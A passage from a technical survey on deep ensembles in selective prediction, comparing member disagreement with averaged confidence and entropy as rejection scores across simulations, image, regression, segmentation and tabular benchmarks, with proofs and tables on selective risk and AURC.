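$$q_z(r) = \frac{1}{1+e^{2\mu r/v_z}}, \qquad v_z = s^2 + \frac{\tau_z^2}{M}$$

Here v is the variance of the mean logit around its correct value. A larger v makes a given r weaker evidence for the predicted class. If τ₁ is larger than τ₀, among cases with the same r, those with more scatter are more likely to be shifted and therefore more likely to be errors. If τ₁ and τ₀ are equal, scatter doesn't help to find errors, and the entropy of the mean-logit probability already ranks cases best.

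Bernardino and Aparicio's main result limits how much scatter can add:

$$\max_r\,\bigl[q_1(r)-q_0(r)\bigr] \;\le\; \frac{0.23}{M}\cdot\frac{\tau_1^2-\tau_0^2}{s^2}$$

The bound follows from two facts. First, the variances v₁ and v₀ differ only by (τ₁² − τ₀²)/M, because averaging over M members divides the variance of their individual noise by M. Second, a small increase in v raises the chance of error by at most 0.23 times the relative increase, and v is never smaller than s². Even if we could infer the regime with certainty from the scatter, the estimated chance of error would change by at most q₁ − q₀.

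At the highest ratio, τ₁ = 1.8, the bound is 0.23 × (3.24 − 0.09)/(0.25M), or 2.9/M. That is about 0.97 for 3 members and 0.06 for 50. Neither error probability can exceed one half, so the bound excludes nothing below six members. Calculating the largest difference directly from the formula for q gives a better idea for small ensembles:

| Simulations with τ₁ = 1.8 | 3 members | 50 members |
|---|---|---|
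| Bound on q₁ − q₀ | 0.97 | 0.06 |
| Largest actual q₁ − q₀ | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Errors captured by disagreement, compared with entropy | −13 points | −57 points |
| Errors captured by a score using mean logit and scatter | +3.4 points | +0.8 points |

Adding members to an ensemble makes it easier to tell whether a case is ordinary or shifted, because the spread of their predictions gives a better estimate of the noise. But the distinction also becomes less useful, because the average prediction is then almost as reliable on shifted cases as on ordinary ones.

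The score in the last row is the chance of error, calculated from the mean logit and the scatter using the model's formulas. Its largest gain over entropy in any setting was 3.7 points. Another score could gain more, because the formulas are for averaged logits and the simulated labels come from averaged probabilities. A logistic regression on entropy and scatter, which doesn't require the formulas, gained little over entropy and sometimes did worse.

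Bernardino and Aparicio also varied μ, s and τ₀ at a ratio of 3. Disagreement did worse by 41 to 66 points in three of the four versions and by 12 to 21 points in the fourth. There, the ensembles were wrong on 11% to 15% of cases, so the queue could not have held all the errors even with a perfect ranking.

These simulations used no trained networks. In the model, members have independent noise apart from u, and the mean logit predicts errors very well, which favours entropy. Real networks can share systematic mistakes and be overconfident in ways the model leaves out. The simulations show how disagreement can fail, but measuring the size of the loss on real data requires trained ensembles.

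### Trained classifiers

*Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* (2026) compared the scores on CIFAR-100 using a deep ensemble of four pretrained image networks, which classified 85.1% of test images correctly.

| Coverage | Accuracy, ranking by averaged confidence | Accuracy, ranking by disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90.3% | 89.0% |
| 80% | 94.2% | 92.4% |
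| 70% | 97.1% | 95.4% |

The AURC was 0.028 for averaged confidence and 0.034 for disagreement. At 90% coverage, with the other 10% of predictions sent to review, averaged confidence would have caught about 41% of the errors and disagreement about 34%. No ranking could have caught more than 67%. The gap of about 8 points between the two methods comes from a single run, but it has the same direction as in the simulations and is smaller than in any of their main settings.

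*On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty* (Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues, 2024) found an even smaller gap between disagreement and predictive entropy, using deep ensembles on four image datasets. Averaged over coverage levels from 50% to 100%, accuracy was 83.02% with random rejection, 90.07% with disagreement and 90.23% with entropy. Disagreement provided 98% of entropy's improvement over random rejection. The best score, 90.30%, came from adding to entropy a measure of how far the members are from their average. This sum in effect counts disagreement twice, and its advantage over entropy alone was about the size of the variation between runs.

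One of Bernardino and Aparicio's approximations helps explain why the two scores can be so close. With two classes and small differences between members, the disagreement score is about

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\bar p(1-\bar p)\,\sigma_a^2$$

where σ_a² is the variance of the members' logits. The factor p̄(1 − p̄) is largest at the decision boundary, just like entropy. If logits scatter by a similar amount on every input, the two scores rank inputs in nearly the same order. The scores separate when some inputs have far more scatter than others for reasons that have little to do with error.

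Disagreement is more valuable when a single network supplies the answer and the others are used only to check it. Schweighofer and colleagues also tested this arrangement, and the best score for finding the network's errors was the average divergence between its probabilities and those of each ensemble member. This score reached 88.23% on the coverage measure, compared with 87.50% for the network's own entropy. If the network gives class 1 a probability of 0.95 but most other members favour class 2, the network's own confidence gives no sign of a possible error, whereas the divergence is large. Disagreement adds less when the prediction is an average, because the average already takes the other members into account.

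The members of some ensembles hardly disagree. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) found disagreement close to zero in both classification and regression on graph data, such as molecules and web links, while each member's own uncertainty remained large. Most of the ensembles' benefit came from more accurate predictions. Low disagreement can still rank predictions well. *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* also tested members that share most of their weights. Their average disagreement on CIFAR-100 was 0.007 nats, compared with 0.110 for the deep ensemble, but ranking by disagreement gave almost the same AURC (0.035 against 0.034).

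Medical image segmentation is a clear exception to the advantage of entropy. A segmentation network labels every pixel of a scan, for example as tumour or healthy tissue, but the user needs one confidence score for the whole image. *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation* (2024) tested several such scores on six radiology datasets, most of which included scans unlike the training data. The best was the average overlap between the outlines drawn by five ensemble members, measured by the Dice score (twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas).

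Averaging entropy over pixels works less well here because pixels at the edge of an object are nearly always uncertain. A large tumour has a long edge, so the prediction can seem uncertain overall even when the outline is good. The benchmark also measured errors with the Dice score, which is based on the overlap between the prediction and an expert's outline. Overlap between ensemble members estimates this score directly, if we treat each member's prediction in turn as the expert's outline.

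This agrees with the argument in *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules* that a rejection score should match the loss. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) reports a similar reversal for an ensemble of five networks that ranked candidate molecules for a measured mass spectrum. Total uncertainty gave the best rejection order overall, but the variance of the ranks did better when a prediction counted as right if the correct molecule was anywhere in the top 20. Confidence in the first candidate is less useful for predicting that outcome.

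### Regression

A regression network predicts a number, so there is no softmax probability to use as a rejection score. If each member predicts a mean μ_m and a variance σ_m² for the noise, the variance of the ensemble's combined prediction is

$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \sigma_m^2}_{\text{noise predicted by members}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m (\mu_m-\bar\mu)^2}_{\text{disagreement}}$$

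*Uncertainty in Gradient Boosting via Ensembles* (2020) measures total uncertainty as the average of the members' predicted variances plus the variance of their predicted means. It uses the second term as the part due to limited knowledge. Entropy can be split in the same way. If five members all predict a house price of 300,000 with a standard deviation of 60,000, they do not disagree, but a typical error will still be large.

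Disagreement can also miss errors that noise does not cause. *Position* (2025) describes an ensemble fitted to synthetic data in which regularisation kept all members from following the true curve in one region. They all made the same mistake there, so disagreement stayed low. They also predicted too much noise, although the data had almost none. This misidentified the source of the uncertainty, but a score that includes the predicted noise would have given some warning of the error.

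Rubi and Katz (2026) ran the broadest test in *Selective Prediction Intervals*. They trained ensembles of five networks for 20 regression tasks, including house prices, protein structure and bone age from X-rays. Each network returns a point estimate and an interval meant to contain the true value 95% of the time. Rubi and Katz then ranked test inputs by the variance of the members' point estimates, by the spread of the members' interval bounds, and by the width of the ensemble's interval.

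Each form of disagreement was worse than interval width at keeping point errors low on accepted inputs in 18 of the 20 tasks. Rubi and Katz scored the results on a scale where 0 matches the ranking by width and 1 is a perfect ranking. On the 18 tabular tasks, the median score was −0.34 for disagreement between point estimates and −0.37 for disagreement between bounds. Both did better than width on a dataset of New York taxi trips, scoring 0.26 and 0.29.

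Width has a built-in advantage in this comparison. The networks always place the point estimate inside the interval, so the error cannot exceed the width when the interval contains the true value. Disagreement also tended to do worse on tasks where width tracked the size of the error more closely (rank correlation about −0.85). This is partly expected because the scale uses width as its zero point.

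The result is less one-sided when the failure is an interval that misses the true value. Wide intervals miss less often, so rejecting them removes many correct intervals. In a single network, width had an AUROC of only 0.38 for detecting misses, which is worse than chance. The two forms of ensemble disagreement reached 0.58 and 0.59, and a separate output that Rubi and Katz trained to predict misses reached 0.79. On a score that penalises both wide intervals and misses, however, the two forms of disagreement did worse than width on 13 and 14 of 19 tasks. For someone who relies on the interval rather than the point estimate, disagreement therefore contains information that width lacks, but it is a weak signal on its own.

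### Consistent answers from retrained ensembles

Disagreement is the right thing to measure when the goal is an answer that does not depend on the random seed. For example, if a bank retrains its model every month, a loan applicant could reasonably object if the decision changed because the new network started from different weights. Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021) designed a rejection rule for this purpose in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*.

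The ensemble uses a sample of trained networks to estimate the mode prediction, which is the class that the training procedure would return most often over all possible seeds. Each member votes for its top class. A two-sided binomial test on the vote counts of the two leading classes then gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if both classes were equally likely to win each vote. If the probability is at most a chosen level α, the ensemble returns the leading class. Otherwise it abstains.

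With the usual α = 0.05, an ensemble of ten answers when the vote is 9 to 1 (p-value 0.021) but abstains at 8 to 2 (0.109). An ensemble of 20 answers at 15 to 5 but abstains at 14 to 6. An ensemble of five, a common size, always abstains because even a unanimous vote has a p-value of 0.0625, so it would need a higher α.

For any input, the probability that the ensemble returns a class other than the mode prediction is guaranteed to be at most α. Two ensembles trained with separate random seeds therefore rarely give different outputs. If the average abstention rate is at most β, the probability that they differ on an input is at most 2(α + β), counting an abstention by only one of them as a difference. For α = 0.05 and β = 0.03, this bound is 16%.

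In practice, the selective ensembles were far more consistent than the bound requires. Black and colleagues trained hundreds of networks on each of seven datasets and compared many ensembles drawn from them. Single networks with different seeds gave conflicting predictions on 57% of test cases in a small German credit dataset and on 4% to 10% in the other six. No two selective ensembles gave conflicting answers on any test case, though ensembles of five could not conflict because they always abstained. The table shows how often larger ensembles abstained, and compares the error rate of an ordinary ensemble of 15 with that of a selective one on the cases it answered.

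| Dataset | Abstained, 10 members | Abstained, 20 members | Errors, ordinary ensemble of 15 | Errors among answers, selective ensemble of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 29.1% | 16.5% | 25.0% | 20.0% |
| Adult (income) | 4.3% | 2.4% | 15.8% | 14.6% |
| Seizure | 2.6% | 1.4% | 2.5% | 1.7% |
| Warfarin dosing | 5.0% | 3.1% | 31.2% | 30.6% |
| Taiwanese credit | 3.9% | 2.3% | 17.8% | 17.0% |
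| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 5.9% | 3.6% | 8.0% | 6.4% |
| Colon tissue | 3.2% | 1.9% | 7.2% | 5.9% |

Black and colleagues also tested networks whose training sets differed by one example. Ensembles of 20 such networks abstained less often than ensembles trained with different seeds on five of the seven datasets, with abstention rates of 7.9% on German credit and 1.0% to 1.8% on the other four. They abstained slightly more often on the seizure data (1.5%) and the colon tissue data (2.3%).

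The guarantee covers only whether retrained ensembles agree. Black and colleagues point out that the mode prediction can be wrong, and that avoiding inconsistent predictions is a different goal from avoiding uncertain ones. The test also ignores confidence. If 20 members each gave the smudged digit a 70% chance of being a 4, they would all vote for 4 and the ensemble would answer.

On the Warfarin data, where the task is to recommend a dose of a blood thinner, the selective ensemble of 15 models abstained on 3.7% of patients. The ordinary ensemble was wrong on a little under half of these patients, so split votes did mark unreliable predictions. But these patients accounted for only about 5% of all its errors. For most of the other patients it got wrong, the members strongly agreed on the wrong dose.

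## Why averaging pushes likely errors down the ranking

Disagreement among ensemble members already lowers their averaged confidence, so there is no need to measure it separately. If five members give a class an average probability of at least 0.99, each must give it at least 0.95, because the probabilities must total at least 4.95 and the other four members can contribute at most 4. If one member gives the class only 0.60, the average is at most 0.92, even if the other four give it a probability of 1.

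In general, an average of at least t requires every member to give at least 1 − M(1 − t):

| Averaged confidence | Lowest possible member, M = 3 | M = 5 | M = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.995 | 0.99 |

Nearly all members of an ensemble have to give a class high probability only when the average is close to 1. In an ensemble of ten, the average can be 0.90 even if one member gives the class a probability of zero, provided the other nine each give it a probability of 1.

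Averaging changes the ranking because it lowers some scores more than others. Suppose one network gives 0.99 to its answers on two photographs, a clear one of a lorry and an odd one of a half-hidden animal. On the lorry, the other four members also give 0.99, so the average is 0.99. On the animal, they give the first network's answer 0.97, 0.85, 0.60 and 0.40, so the average drops to 0.76. The ensemble therefore ranks the animal below the lorry, although the first network scored them equally.

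This reordering helps only if the inputs that drop are wrong more often than those that stay.

### A proof for low coverage

Ding, Cao and Luo (2023) proved in *Top-Ambiguity Samples Matter* that, under three assumptions, a deep ensemble has a lower selective risk than any of its members, at least when coverage is low enough.

For some losses, a much shorter proof is enough. Jensen's inequality states that a convex function of an average is at most the average of the function's values. The logarithmic loss is convex in the probability of the correct class, so an ensemble's loss never exceeds the average loss of its members. The error rate is not convex, so an ensemble's error rate can be higher than its members' average. In the earlier example, three members give one of two classes probabilities of 0.55, 0.55 and 0.05. If that class is correct, their average logarithmic loss is 1.40 and the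 ensemble's is 0.96. But two of the three members are right, while the ensemble, which gives the class a probability of 0.38, is wrong. Selective risk is more complicated still, because whether a classifier accepts an input depends on the scores of all the other inputs.

Earlier proofs for ordinary classification assumed that the members' estimation errors are unbiased, uncorrelated and identically distributed, which is unrealistic for networks trained on the same data. Ding and colleagues instead divide inputs into two idealised groups and assume the following:

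1. On *definite* inputs, all members give identical probabilities. On *ambiguous* inputs, the members' probabilities can be correlated in any way, but their joint probability density has a finite maximum. This rules out members that move in lockstep.
2. Among inputs that a single member scores close to 1, the error rate is higher on ambiguous inputs than on definite ones.
3. A single member gives scores close to 1 to some inputs of both groups.

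It follows that the ensemble hardly ever gives a very high score to an ambiguous input:

$$P(\text{averaged confidence}\ge t \mid \text{ambiguous}) \;\le\; M^{M-1}\,B\,(1-t)^M$$

B is the sum over classes of each class's maximum joint density. It is smaller when the members' probabilities are more spread out, so a low B means high diversity. The exponent is M because, as shown above, the average can reach t only if all M members fall within M(1 − t) of 1, and a region that is narrow in M directions has a tiny volume. With five members, halving the distance between t and 1 divides the bound by 32, whereas with a single network it only about halves the share of ambiguous inputs above the threshold.

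In an extreme case, there are two classes, and the members' probabilities are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. A single network then has a confidence of at least 0.99 on 2% of inputs. B is 2, so the bound for five members is about one input in 8 million. Real members are strongly correlated, which makes B far larger.

Ding and colleagues then bound the ensemble's selective risk at threshold t:

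$$R_E(t) \;\le\; R_*(t\mid \text{definite}) + \frac{\gamma(1-t)^M}{\gamma(1-t)^M + P(\kappa_*\ge t,\ \text{definite})}$$

Here R_* and κ_* are the selective risk and confidence of a single member, and γ is M^(M−1) · B times the share of ambiguous inputs. The fraction limits how many of the accepted inputs can be ambiguous. It goes to zero as t approaches 1, because (1 − t)^M shrinks much faster than the number of definite inputs above the threshold. The ensemble's risk then approaches a single member's risk on definite inputs. A single member accepts some ambiguous inputs at every threshold, and it makes more errors on those.

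Suppose a single network accepts 45% of inputs, made up of 42 percentage points of definite inputs with an error rate of 0.5% and 3 points of ambiguous inputs with an error rate of 10%. Its selective risk is 1.1%. The ensemble gives the ambiguous inputs lower scores and accepts other definite inputs instead. If these also have an error rate of 0.5%, the risk at the same coverage falls to 0.5%.

The theorem guarantees a lower risk at every coverage below some value φ₀, but it does not say how large φ₀ is.

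### Ensembling only half of the inputs

The division into definite and ambiguous inputs came from an experiment on three image datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN) and three text datasets. The text tasks are to decide whether two passages mean the same thing (MRPC), whether a paragraph answers a question (QNLI), and how two sentences are logically related (MNLI). Ding and colleagues trained five ensemble members on each dataset and ranked the test inputs by the spread of the members' probabilities. They then built two hybrids. One used the ensemble on the half of inputs with the most spread and a single member on the rest, and the other did the reverse.

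On every dataset, the first hybrid's risk-coverage curve nearly matched the full ensemble's, and the second hybrid's nearly matched the single member's. The same happened with three other image architectures, with ImageNet100 (photographs in 100 classes) and with ensembles of 20 members.

Part of this result is automatic, since replacing an average with one of its members changes little where the members are close together. But the experiment also shows that they are close together on a large share of inputs, because the spread in all six datasets was concentrated near zero, with a long tail. This supports treating many inputs as definite.

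| Dataset | AURC, single network | AURC, ensemble of five | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.0066 | 0.0051 | 23% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.0793 | 0.0673 | 15% |
| SVHN | 0.0047 | 0.0037 | 21% |
| MRPC | 0.0654 | 0.0561 | 14% |
| QNLI | 0.0222 | 0.0173 | 22% |
| MNLI | 0.0515 | 0.0465 | 10% |

Ensembles are also more accurate, which lowers AURC even without a better ranking. To separate the two effects, Ding and colleagues trained one network on CIFAR-10 with twice the usual number of units in each layer and about four times the parameters. It matched the accuracy of an ensemble of four ordinary networks, but its AURC was 0.0089, compared with 0.0049 for the ensemble and 0.0070 for one ordinary network. The large network made more errors among its most confident predictions. This is one architecture on one dataset, but it shows that an ensemble's accuracy alone does not explain its AURC.

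On five of the six datasets, the ensemble had a lower selective risk than the single member at every coverage. On MRPC, the single member did better at around 30% and 90% coverage. Ding and colleagues attribute this to the small test set of about 400 examples. At 30% coverage, a classifier accepts about 120 of them, so one error changes the risk by about 0.8 percentage points. Noise is a plausible explanation, but the test set is also too small to confirm the theory.

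They also estimated φ₀, but they could not measure B, so they tried a range of values. With B at 1 million, the estimated guarantee extended to 73% coverage on CIFAR-10, 77% on SVHN, 53% on QNLI and 32% on CIFAR-100, but there was no guarantee for MNLI. B can easily be larger. If all five members gave the same class more than 0.99 on just 1% of ambiguous inputs, B would be at least 100 million, because that 1% would occupy a region with a volume of 0.01⁵. At 100 million, the guarantee also disappears for SVHN and QNLI. The actual advantage on these datasets therefore extends further than the proof can explain. Ding and colleagues suggest that definite inputs are numerous and nearly always score close to 1, so they form a layer at the top of the ensemble's ranking, with the ambiguous inputs below it.

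### Where the differences between members come from

Averaging helps only if the members differ, even when they share the same training data and architecture. The standard explanation for how they differ, which Gillis and Trappenberg credit to Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan, uses a loss landscape. Each setting of a network's weights is a point on a map, and the training loss is the height at that point. Training moves downhill into a basin of low loss. Networks with different random starts end in different basins, separated by high ground, and make different predictions. Fort and colleagues found that networks from a single training path make similar predictions, even when their weights are far apart on the map.

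Distance in weight space is a poor guide to diversity, because reordering a network's hidden units, along with their connections, moves it to a distant point without changing any prediction. Ensembles may therefore not need members from separate basins. Lion, Noci and colleagues (2024) tested this possibility in *How Good is a Single Basin?*. To check whether networks share a basin, they averaged the weights instead of the predictions. For deep ensembles on CIFAR-100, random mixtures of the members' weights were 68 points less accurate than the members, which showed that the members lay in different basins.

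In one experiment, five ensemble members started from the same partly trained network so that they would stay in one loss basin. Each then continued training in a separate run with its own data order. Mixing their weights did not reduce accuracy.

| Test accuracy | Single networks | Five members in one basin | Deep ensemble of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.01% | 94.17% | 94.43% |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.44% | 75.92% | 78.15% |
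| Tiny ImageNet (200 classes) | 55.36% | 59.83% | 62.85% |

The single-basin ensembles kept most of the gain on CIFAR-10 but only about half of it on CIFAR-100. Lion and colleagues then trained members within one basin to imitate the members of a deep ensemble, and the gap narrowed considerably. A single basin therefore contains more varied solutions than ordinary training finds there. This method requires training a complete deep ensemble first, so independent random starts remain the simplest source of diversity. The comparison measures accuracy, not directly the ranking of errors.

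### Rescaling scores and reordering predictions

Ensembles often improve calibration, but this alone does not explain their lower selective risk. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) show that a correction that preserves the order of the scores can improve calibration but not the ranking, whereas averaging can change the order. Suppose a network gives its predicted classes for inputs x and y confidences of 0.97 and 0.95, and a second network gives those same classes 0.61 and 0.93. The averages are 0.79 for x and 0.94 for y, so y now ranks above x. Averaging can change the order because the second network adds information about each input, which a correction based only on the first network's score lacks.

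Temperature scaling is a partial exception, since it can reorder inputs when there are three or more classes. It barely changed the ranking in Rabanser and Papernot's experiments, which is better evidence that such swaps are rare than their argument that each pair of inputs can change places only at isolated temperatures. That argument doesn't rule out many swaps, because changing the temperature swaps every pair with a single crossing point between the old and new values.

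Their main result is an error budget for the gap between a classifier and a perfect ranking. At coverage c, the gap is the accuracy that a perfect ranking would have on accepted inputs minus the accuracy that the classifier actually has. Averaged over all coverages, it equals E-AURC. They bound it by the sum of five parts:

| Part | What it measures | What can reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes noise | Errors that even the best possible classifier would make on the accepted inputs | Cleaner labels; otherwise nothing |
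| Approximation error | How far the classifier falls short of the best possible one on these inputs | Larger or pretrained networks |
| Ranking error | Accuracy lost by accepting the wrong inputs | Ensembles, or a separate network trained to predict errors |
| Statistical noise | Chance variation from a finite test set, proportional to 1/√n | More held-out data |
| Practical slack | Imperfect optimisation and distribution shift | Better training, adaptation to new data |

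With A for the accepted inputs, A* for an equally large set of the inputs most likely to be right, and η(x) for the true chance that the classifier's answer on x is right, the ranking error is

$$\varepsilon_{\text{rank}}(c) = \mathbb{E}[\eta(x)\mid x\in A^*] - \mathbb{E}[\eta(x)\mid x\in A]$$

Suppose a classifier can accept one of two inputs, and its answer has a 95% chance of being right on the first and a 70% chance on the second. If it accepts the second, its ranking error is 25 points. If both answers have a 70% chance, neither choice is better and the ranking error is zero. The gap to a perfect ranking is still 30 points, because a perfect ranking would order the answers by whether they turn out to be right.

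The five parts overlap, so they cannot simply be added together. The best possible classifier's error rate on the accepted inputs plus the actual classifier's excess error on them already equals the selective risk, and the gap can never exceed the selective risk. The budget is more useful as a list of causes to check. One change can also affect several causes: an ensemble can reduce approximation error by being more accurate and ranking error by reordering inputs, but it cannot remove Bayes noise. Rabanser and Papernot found lower accuracy at a given coverage on CIFAR images with conflicting human labels.

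They compared ways of scoring confidence on CIFAR-100 with a small convolutional network and two larger ones, ResNet-18 and WideResNet-50. For all three, temperature scaling improved calibration but left the gap largely unchanged. Self-adaptive training, which partly replaces doubtful training labels with the network's own predictions, reduced the gap slightly, and deep ensembles of five networks reduced it most. The ensemble of small networks gave probabilities that were close to correct on average, with a calibration error of only 1.9%, but its ranking was still far from perfect, with an E-AURC of 0.065. Ding and colleagues' results for a larger architecture on the same dataset imply an ensemble E-AURC of about 0.034.

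A second experiment tested how much information about errors the confidence scores lacked. Rabanser and Papernot trained a small extra network to predict from a ResNet-18's internal features whether the ResNet's answer would be wrong. If the extra network predicts errors better than the classifier's own confidence does, the ranking could be improved. On CIFAR-100, the extra network's advantage over a single network grew substantially during training, with or without temperature scaling, but its advantage over the deep ensemble and self-adaptive training stayed near zero. On Stanford Cars, a set of photographs of 196 car models, it had little advantage over the deep ensemble but more over the other methods. On CIFAR-10, no method did much worse than the others. An extra network can gain an advantage by correcting overconfidence, but that would not explain why the advantage persisted after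 temperature scaling.

### Errors that every member shares

Averaging cannot lower the score of a wrong answer that all members give with high confidence. If five members each assign 0.99 to the same wrong class, the average is 0.99 and the error stays near the top of the ranking. These errors are in the first term of the bound on selective risk. That term is a single member's risk on definite inputs, and it does not depend on the number of members.

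The selective risk of the ensembles that Ding and colleagues trained shows how common such errors are:

| Coverage | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5.31% | 2.44% | 24.66% |
| 70% | 0.17% | 0.34% | 9.78% |
| 50% | 0.11% | 0.29% | 2.95% |
| 30% | 0.13% | 0.22% | 0.75% |
| 10% | 0.10% | 0.21% | 0.33% |

On CIFAR-10, rejecting the least confident half of the images removes nearly all the errors, but raising the threshold further has almost no effect. About one in a thousand answers is wrong even among the most confident tenth. On SVHN, going from 70% to 10% coverage rejects six sevenths of the remaining answers but lowers the error rate by less than 40%. These few errors weigh heavily in AURC because they are near the top of the ranking.

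Some of them are not the classifier's mistakes. Ding and colleagues inspected the 73 SVHN training images that were hardest to learn and found that all 73 had wrong labels. Among the 50 hardest images in each of the CIFAR datasets, they found only one. They then searched the hardest 1% of the SVHN training and test images by hand, removed those they judged mislabelled, and retrained:

| AURC on SVHN | Single network | Ensemble of five | Reduction |
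|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 0.0047 | 0.0037 | 21% |
| After removing mislabelled images | 0.0012 | 0.0006 | 48% |

After the test set was cleaned, both classifiers improved greatly, and the relative benefit of the ensemble more than doubled. When a test label is wrong, a correct and unanimous answer can count as a confident error, which no ranking method can fix. The cleaning also removed some images that people could not read and some that showed no digit, so part of the improvement comes from an easier test.

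Other shared errors are real mistakes. If most photographs of malignant lesions in a training set included a ruler, every member could learn to treat rulers as a sign of cancer. Changing the random seed would not prevent this, because all members train on data with the same misleading pattern.

Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, measured how much variation an ensemble misses when all its members train on the same data. They randomly reweighted the training examples many times and trained a new ensemble each time. Disagreement within each ensemble comes from the random seeds, while differences between the ensembles' averages come from the data. The data part was about 11% as large as the seed part on CIFAR-10, 30% on ImageNet, 37% on a set of news articles, and 66% on a skin lesion dataset with only 900 training images. A deep ensemble captures only the seed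 part, so it misses more when data are scarce. Even reweighting would not expose the ruler problem, because rulers would still be linked with cancer in nearly every reweighted copy of the data.

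## How ensembles compare with single networks on familiar data

When the test data resemble the training data, deep ensembles usually come first in comparisons of rejection methods, but often only slightly ahead of a single network's maximum softmax probability. Ensembles can lead because they make fewer errors or because they rank their remaining errors lower in confidence, and most comparisons don't separate these effects.

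### Eighteen methods on 44 datasets

Pugnana and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, on 20 image datasets and 24 tabular ones. Many of the 18 methods they compared train a network specifically for rejection. Some add an "abstain" class, others add an output that learns which inputs to accept at a chosen coverage, and others train a second model to predict the classifier's errors. The simplest method sets a threshold on the maximum softmax probability of an ordinary network. The ensembles of ten networks used either mean member confidence (ENS+SR) or entropy (ENS).

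All the methods used the same architecture on a given dataset. They had 60% of the data for training, 10% for choosing settings, 10% for setting the threshold and 20% for testing, with seven target coverages from 70% to 99%. Some tasks are much harder than others, so Pugnana and colleagues averaged a relative error:

$$\text{relative error} = \frac{\text{error rate on accepted inputs}}{\text{error rate of always guessing the most common class, on the same inputs}}$$

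A value of 0 means no errors, and a value of 1 means the classifier does no better than always giving the same answer.

| Relative error | Binary tasks, 99% coverage | Binary, 70% | Multiclass tasks, 99% | Multiclass, 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of ten (ENS+SR) | 0.485 | 0.365 | 0.182 | 0.117 |
| Single network, maximum softmax probability | 0.488 | 0.363 | 0.197 | 0.127 |
| Second model that predicts the loss (REG) | 0.544 | 0.529 | 0.256 | 0.256 |

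An ensemble of ten networks did no better on average than a single network on binary tasks, but its relative error was about 8% lower on multiclass tasks. Both the ensemble and the single network did far better than REG, which uses only half the training data to train its classifier and the other half to learn where that classifier fails.

Relative error can understate the benefit of rejection, because rejecting inputs also changes the denominator. Suppose 30% of loan applicants default and a classifier is wrong on 12% of all applicants, so its relative error is 12/30, or 0.40. At 70% coverage, it is wrong on 6% of the applicants it still classifies, and 20% of those applicants default, so its relative error is 6/20, or 0.30. Rejection has halved the error rate but reduced the relative error by only a quarter.

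This shift in the class mix is common. On seven binary datasets where the rarer class made up at most 25% of the data, all methods, including ensembles, rejected that class disproportionately, except two designed to preserve the ranking between the classes. At 70% coverage, 11 of the 18 methods had more than halved the rarer class's share among accepted inputs, compared with its share in the data. A bank that passes rejected applications to its staff would therefore send them a disproportionate share of the bad ones, and Pugnana and colleagues warn that staff could learn to read a rejection as a sign of a bad applicant.

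To test whether the differences between methods were larger than chance, they ranked the methods from best to worst and averaged each method's ranks. The Friedman test checks whether the average ranks differ more than they would if all methods were equally good. The Nemenyi test then sets the smallest gap in average rank that counts as a significant difference between two methods. For k methods and N datasets, this gap is

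$$q\sqrt{\frac{k(k+1)}{6N}}$$

where q is about 3.5 for 18 methods at the usual 5% level. With 22 datasets, each counted once, two methods would have to be more than five places apart.

ENS+SR had the best average rank at every coverage, for both binary and multiclass tasks, but between 8 and 14 methods were statistically tied at the top. A tie is weak evidence that two methods are equally good, because the test requires a large gap to separate them. ENS+SR could rank first on binary tasks at 70% coverage despite a slightly higher mean relative error because ranks don't measure how much better one method is than another. The entropy-based ensemble did significantly worse than the top methods at one or more coverages.

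Pugnana and colleagues also fixed the error rate instead of the coverage, using Geifman and El-Yaniv's procedure. Their strictest target was a tenth of the error rate of always guessing the most common class. At this target, the ensemble (ENS+SR) accepted 48% of inputs on average. The only method that accepted more, at 56%, sets its threshold by cross-validation and so needs no separate held-out set. The ensemble's actual error rate was about a third of the target, the lowest ratio of any method, so it could have accepted more inputs.

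Pugnana and colleagues trained each method on a single split of each dataset and resampled only the test data, so their results don't include variation between training runs. They used one architecture per dataset and no text datasets. They also note that tree-based models, which they did not test, are the state of the art on tabular data.

### One network against ten on ImageNet

In *probly*, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) introduced a Python package for measuring uncertainty and used it to compare a single network with 23 alternatives on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. Every method started from a pretrained ResNet-50, a standard image network, and each ensemble had ten members.

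For selective prediction, they ranked images by total uncertainty, which for ensembles is predictive entropy, and measured the area under the curve of accuracy against rejection rate, which equals 1 minus the AURC. They also tested whether each method's estimate of epistemic uncertainty, which for deep ensembles is the disagreement score, could separate ImageNet photographs from out-of-distribution images. The "near" out-of-distribution images show objects similar to the ImageNet classes, while the "far" ones are textures and wildlife photographs.

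| | AURC, ImageNet | AURC, CIFAR-10 | AUROC, ImageNet against near images | AUROC, ImageNet against far images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.073 | 0.007 | 77.7% | 77.9% |
| Deep ensemble | 0.065 | 0.003 | 78.3% | 82.0% |
| Credal wrapper (same ten networks) | 0.070 | 0.003 | 80.0% | 82.8% |
| BatchEnsemble | 0.088 | 0.007 | 75.1% | 76.1% |
| SubEnsemble | 0.098 | 0.006 | 68.1% | 73.3% |
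| DDU (one network) | 0.072 | 0.005 | 68.1% | 79.8% |

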